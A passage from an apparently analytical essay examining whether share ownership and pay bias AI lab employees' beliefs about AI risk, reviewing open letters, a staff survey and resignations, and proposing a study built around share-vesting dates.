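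Thomas may be right that friends and colleagues matter more than shares. Identification with a group can change people's views at any salary, and the experiments on money don't suggest that money is the stronger influence. But the two are hard to separate at a company where nearly everyone owns shares. If shares make each person slightly too optimistic, each also spends the day with colleagues who are slightly too optimistic, and will experience this as social influence. One researcher who gives up shares would escape only a small part of the shares' effect, and paying everybody in cash might do more.

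A larger bias also doesn't justify keeping a smaller one. Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, that staff should both refuse the shares and have a plan for dealing with their friends' influence.

### What introspection can settle

Thomas can report reliably on some things, such as whether thoughts of money come up during an argument. But the lawsuit experiments suggest that a stake affects people earlier, by changing which evidence seems convincing. A researcher who has read a safety report too generously will feel that they are just following the evidence, as an unbiased researcher would. Thomas's confidence should therefore change an outsider's view only a little, and Scholl can't use Thomas's answers to show that there is a bias either.

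Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to help much. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues told some students about it before they bargained. These students expected the other side to be biased, but did not change their own guesses about what the judge would decide.

Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case worked better. Only 4% of pairs who did this failed to settle, compared with 35% of those who didn't, and the two sides' guesses were much closer together. Carlsmith's post is a long exercise of this kind, although he wrote it before he had any Anthropic shares to protect. Repeating the exercise once he owns the shares would be more useful.

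## What does evidence from the labs show, and what could tell the accounts apart?

During 2026, many well-paid people at AI labs said publicly that the technology they build could be disastrous. So the simplest version of the worry about pay, that it convinces everyone at a lab that the work is safe, is wrong. It's much harder to tell from these statements whether pay strengthened or weakened anyone's beliefs.

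### A letter that the bosses signed too

On July 28, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI could soon advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It had 1,171 signatures the next day, and the software developer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324.

Anthropic and OpenAI employees who signed the letter were agreeing with their bosses, so their signatures are not good evidence that high pay leaves people's doubts intact. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. OpenAI also issued a supportive statement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

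The request was also mild. The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, and they wrote that competition makes it hard for any company to do so alone. Someone who accepts this has a reason to keep working at a lab while fearing where the work will lead, so the belief that others would carry on without them counts toward C in the ratio D / (D + C).

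The number of signatures doesn't show what share of lab staff agree. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees. Some people may have declined to sign because they weren't worried, and others because they thought the letter was too weak.

Signing a different letter probably took more courage. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes staff calling for limits on military AI while their employers were reportedly negotiating the kind of government deal that Anthropic had refused. Well-paid employees will evidently oppose their company on some policies. But the letter was about what the companies should permit, and employees can disagree with their company about that without doubting that its models are safe.

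### What Anthropic's staff expect

Surveys can reach people who would never sign a letter. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US adults. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey took place in August 2026 and covered 1,334 staff, roughly a quarter of the company, and 10,980 adults.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
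|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030 | 5% of workers | More than half |

These gaps are large, but they concern how capable AI will be, and someone who expects very capable AI may welcome it or fear it. The researchers also put each person's answers into an economic model. The median staff member's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the median adult. Shareholders would like that forecast to be right, but people who joined a lab because they feared powerful AI would also expect rapid progress.

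Sacher and colleagues think the two groups differ mainly in their experience of AI. The answers about time saved fit this explanation, although people who find AI useful may also be more likely to work at a lab.

One result counts slightly against the idea that lab staff believe whatever is comfortable. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Staff therefore didn't seem to play down this harm. But this is a weak test, because admitting that AI may eliminate jobs is unlikely to lower a lab's share price and may even raise it.

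The main findings don't relate staff members' answers to their pay, and a single survey can't show whether working at Anthropic changed anyone's mind. Answers to the Nobel question also can't vary much with pay, since 91% of staff agree.

Anthropic follows individual employees over time for other purposes. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that individual employees produced more after adopting new AI tools. Peter McCrory co-wrote both this study and the survey. The company therefore has data on its employees' expectations and work, and it presumably knows when their shares vest. No known study has combined such records to relate lab pay to beliefs about risk.

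### People who left

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

He told Mills that Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and that he left two months short of that. Giving up that money makes his warning more credible. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but his warning could hardly raise their value.

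His resignation is weaker evidence about how pay affects belief. If high pay protects private doubts, we would expect some well-paid people to keep their doubts and eventually act on them, but we would expect the same if pay had no effect on belief. The size of the award he gave up also isn't public.

Coxon's memory of starting out is more interesting for the theory. He was one of eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whom *New York Magazine* interviewed. According to 不懂经's Chinese commentary on the interviews, *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), he said the job at first felt much like any other mathematical research, and that he could leave the philosophical and strategic questions to other people. By the time he left, he was frightened of the next models.

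Someone who isn't thinking about whether the work is dangerous has no conflict to resolve. The Stanford students had to face their conflict after an hour, but a researcher whose job is to improve training methods could probably avoid thinking about the danger for years, whatever the pay.

The eight left in different years, some because they objected to military work and some because they thought they could study unemployment better from outside. The commentary says that they knew about the risks of AI when they joined, but that their trust in the labs' leaders later changed.

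This seems to count against the idea that researchers with similar offers elsewhere come to believe more and more in their own lab. But people who lose faith in an employer are the ones who leave, so interviews with them would show lost trust even if most of their colleagues had grown more loyal.

We also can't say what part money played in the other resignations, because we don't know how many people had similar doubts and stayed. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several researchers who worked on safeguards left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week of each other in February. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in the autumn and argued that labs should be run like nuclear plants.

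The timing of resignations could help a little. Mills points out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had presumably already received their shares. If doubters wait for the money, resignations over safety should be more common just after large awards vest. Such a pattern would show that pay keeps doubters in their jobs and that at least some of them keep their doubts while they wait.

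### People who stayed

Coxon wasn't the first to resign with such a warning. But according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), it was new for important staff who were still at Anthropic to agree publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

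This is the best single piece of evidence that someone can hold a senior job at a lab and have grave doubts. But his number doesn't contradict his employer's public position. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks" in its prospectus, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. His statement that the company isn't clearly on track is more pointed, because it concerns Anthropic's own performance.

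Hubinger's remarks combine deep worry about the technology with confidence in his employer's intentions. High pay across the industry would produce this combination if it lets people keep their doubts about AI but leaves them needing a reason to prefer their own lab. An honest, well-informed person would say the same if both the worry and the confidence were warranted.

### Choice, knowledge and candor

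Almost everything above has more than one explanation because people choose their employers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan, for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Hubinger thinks Anthropic is trying its best. Selection could explain this difference even if working somewhere doesn't change people's opinion of it. Someone who shared the view Adler describes would be unlikely to apply to Anthropic, and Anthropic might well reject them after its culture interviews. The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to measure the same person's beliefs before and after something changes.

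Lab staff may also know more than outsiders. They can use models before release, see which safety tests went badly and hear the arguments behind decisions. A researcher who becomes more confident or more frightened after joining may therefore be responding to something they learned there.

Unlike wishful thinking, though, better knowledge should improve forecasts. Staff and informed outsiders could predict events that will be settled within months, such as whether independent testers will break a new model's safeguards in their first week. If the staff were more confident than the outsiders but no more accurate, their confidence would be hard to attribute to inside knowledge.

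Executives and researchers may be more or less worried than their public statements suggest. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear elsewhere. If he's right, their public statements make them look calmer than they are. People who think talk of extinction is good for business suspect that the public statements exaggerate the fear. A prospectus can't settle this, since a company has legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might go wrong.

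Anonymous surveys are better, but a job title and a start date may be enough to identify someone. Survey researchers sometimes address this with a list experiment. For example, they could show half of 1,000 employees four harmless statements and ask each person only how many they agree with. The other half would see the same four plus "My lab should delay its next model". Nobody reveals which statements they agree with, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who want a delay.

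The extra privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for asking all 1,000 people directly. A list experiment could show whether people are hiding strong doubts, but it would be too imprecise to detect a small effect of pay.

### Four events and four accounts

Some events at a lab should change a researcher's beliefs in different directions, depending on which account is right. The table gives predictions for a researcher's private confidence that the lab is handling the risks well. Under the identity account, this confidence comes from belonging to the lab, and under the financial-interest account, it comes from owning the lab's shares.

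| Event | Dissonance | Self-perception | Identity | Financial interest | Accounts that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share value jumps while staff are bound | Falls | Falls | Same, or a small rise for everyone | Rises most for the largest holders | Dissonance and self-perception |
| A restriction on selling ends | Same, or a small rise | Rises among those who stay | Same | Falls among those who sell | Dissonance and self-perception, if there is a rise |
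| Researcher refuses a higher offer | Rises | Rises | Same, or a small rise | Same | Dissonance and self-perception, perhaps identity |
| Lab assigns the researcher to defend a policy, instead of asking for volunteers | Rises less than for a volunteer | Rises less than for a volunteer | Same as for a volunteer | Same as for a volunteer | Dissonance and self-perception; identity and financial interest |

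**A jump in share value** gives people who are waiting for their shares to vest a better outside reason to stay. According to dissonance theory they then have less need to believe in the lab, like the cadets who still needed ROTC to avoid the draft. Self-perception theory gives the same prediction because "I'm here for the money" has become a more convincing explanation. (For someone who feels guilty about getting rich, the jump could add to the dissonance and reverse the first prediction.)

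On the identity account, a higher share price makes the lab more prestigious, which may strengthen researchers' attachment to it. This should affect researchers with few shares about as much as those with many. If financial interest drives belief, a higher share price should have more effect on the beliefs of researchers who hold more shares.

Anthropic's listing produced a large change of this kind, though mostly downward. Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by November 28. Most employees couldn't sell most of their shares during that time. A fall in value reverses the predictions, so employees' confidence in the lab should grow under dissonance theory and shrink under the financial-interest account. But bad news about a company could lower both its share price and an unbiased researcher's opinion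 of it.

**The end of a selling restriction** should matter less for dissonance than a vesting date does, because the restriction only delays the money. But a researcher who used to think "I can't afford to leave" now has the cash and may need a better reason to stay. In self-perception theory, staying is also stronger evidence of belief when the researcher doesn't need the salary. Someone who sells everything might infer that they have doubts, but wanting to buy a house explains the sale just as well.

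The identity account predicts no change in confidence when the restriction on selling ends, because that doesn't affect whether people feel they belong. The financial-interest account predicts lower confidence among people who sell, since they then have less to lose if the lab fails. But people with doubts are probably keener to sell in the first place, so researchers should compare everyone who is allowed to sell, whether or not they do, with similar people who aren't yet allowed to.

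**Refusing a higher offer** is the least useful event for telling the accounts apart. Dissonance theory predicts that a researcher who refuses will believe in her lab more, because the forgone money conflicts with her decision to stay. Self-perception theory predicts the same, because she can remember turning down the money and infer that the lab must matter to her. The rival's approach may also strengthen her belief by reminding her that she belongs to her lab, though she may have refused because she already identified strongly with it.

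Refusing doesn't change how many shares she owns, so the financial-interest account predicts no change in her confidence. But if the lab offers her more shares to stay, that account also predicts an increase, and all four accounts may then predict the same result.

A researcher assigned to defend a policy can attribute what she says to the assignment, so dissonance theory and self-perception theory both predict that she will change her mind less than a volunteer would. On the other two accounts, the assignment shouldn't matter, because she speaks for her own group and owns the same shares either way.

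A lab could test this fairly easily by choosing at random which presenters to ask and which to instruct. The 19-country experiment suggests the two groups would not detectably differ. That result would be hard to interpret because it would fit the identity and financial-interest accounts as well as the old idea from incentive theory that people persuade themselves by thinking up arguments.

Dissonance theory and self-perception theory do not clearly predict opposite changes in any row. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what people believed beforehand, because only self-perception theory predicts that a jump in the share price will weaken the confidence of people who never doubted the lab.

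### A study built around vesting dates

Vesting dates are more useful than share prices because each employee's contract sets them in advance and they differ between employees. A study of vesting could follow Staw's lottery study, because vesting also removes an outside reason for staying, although the dates aren't random.

Independent academics could recruit employees who have a large award vesting in about two months, and colleagues in similar jobs whose next large award vests at least six months later. Both groups would hear the same company news. The academics would question everyone twice before the first group's vesting date and twice after it. They should publish their plans in advance and never show the labs individual answers.

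The most important question would be how likely the participant thinks the lab's next model is to cause serious harm. Other questions could cover confidence in the lab's safety plan, outside job offers and any talks the participant gave in the meantime. Receiving several million dollars could well make people more cheerful in general, so a few forecasts on matters unrelated to the lab would show whether that explained the change in their answers.

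Some participants will resign once they have their shares. The investigators would have to keep questioning them and count them in their original group, so that the average doesn't rise just because doubters leave.

Greater confidence after vesting would support the dissonance or self-perception account, and participants' earlier answers could help distinguish the two. The financial-interest account predicts lower confidence if people sell their shares. If they keep the shares, both this account and the identity account predict little change.

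A simple formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level:

n = 2 × 7.84 × 2(1 − *r*) / *d*².

Here *d* is the difference in average change between the groups, measured in standard deviations of belief, and *r* is the correlation between a person's answers before and after. The 7.84 comes from the chosen error rates. If *r* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.2, then n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.4 / 0.04, or about 157.

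| Difference to detect (*d*) | People per group if *r* = 0.8 | People per group if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 140 |
| 0.2 | 157 | 314 |
| 0.1 | 628 | 1,255 |

A difference of 0.2 seems a sensible target, since arguing for the fee rise moved students in the 19-country experiment by 0.26. If a quarter of participants stopped answering, the study would need to start with about 210 people in each group. More than three times that total answered Anthropic's survey. But only some employees have a large award vesting at the right time, so the academics would probably have to recruit at several labs or keep enrolling people for a year or more.

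Separating dissonance from self-perception would take far more people, because the academics would have to compare the effect of vesting on doubters with its effect on believers. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between those two effects would take about 1,250 people in total, even if nobody dropped out and doubters and believers were equally common.

With 157 people per group, the margin of error would be about 0.14 standard deviations. If the study found no difference at all, it would rule out effects much larger than that, but not a small yearly drift that adds up over a career.

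The comparison has a weakness that Staw's did not. Vesting dates depend on when people joined, and people who joined a lab in different years may have different beliefs. The two rounds of questions before the vesting date would help by showing whether the groups' beliefs were already diverging.

A lab that isn't yet publicly traded could get better evidence by using chance, as the draft lottery did. When employees want to sell more shares than investors will buy, the lab could draw lots to decide who sells. Comparing the winners with the losers would be a clean test of whether a smaller stake changes belief.

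Labs may be reluctant to help. A listed company in particular might not want a record of how many employees privately think its next model is dangerous. Academics could instead recruit employees directly and ask them to report their own vesting dates. They wouldn't need a lab's permission, but the employees with the most to lose might be the least willing to take part.
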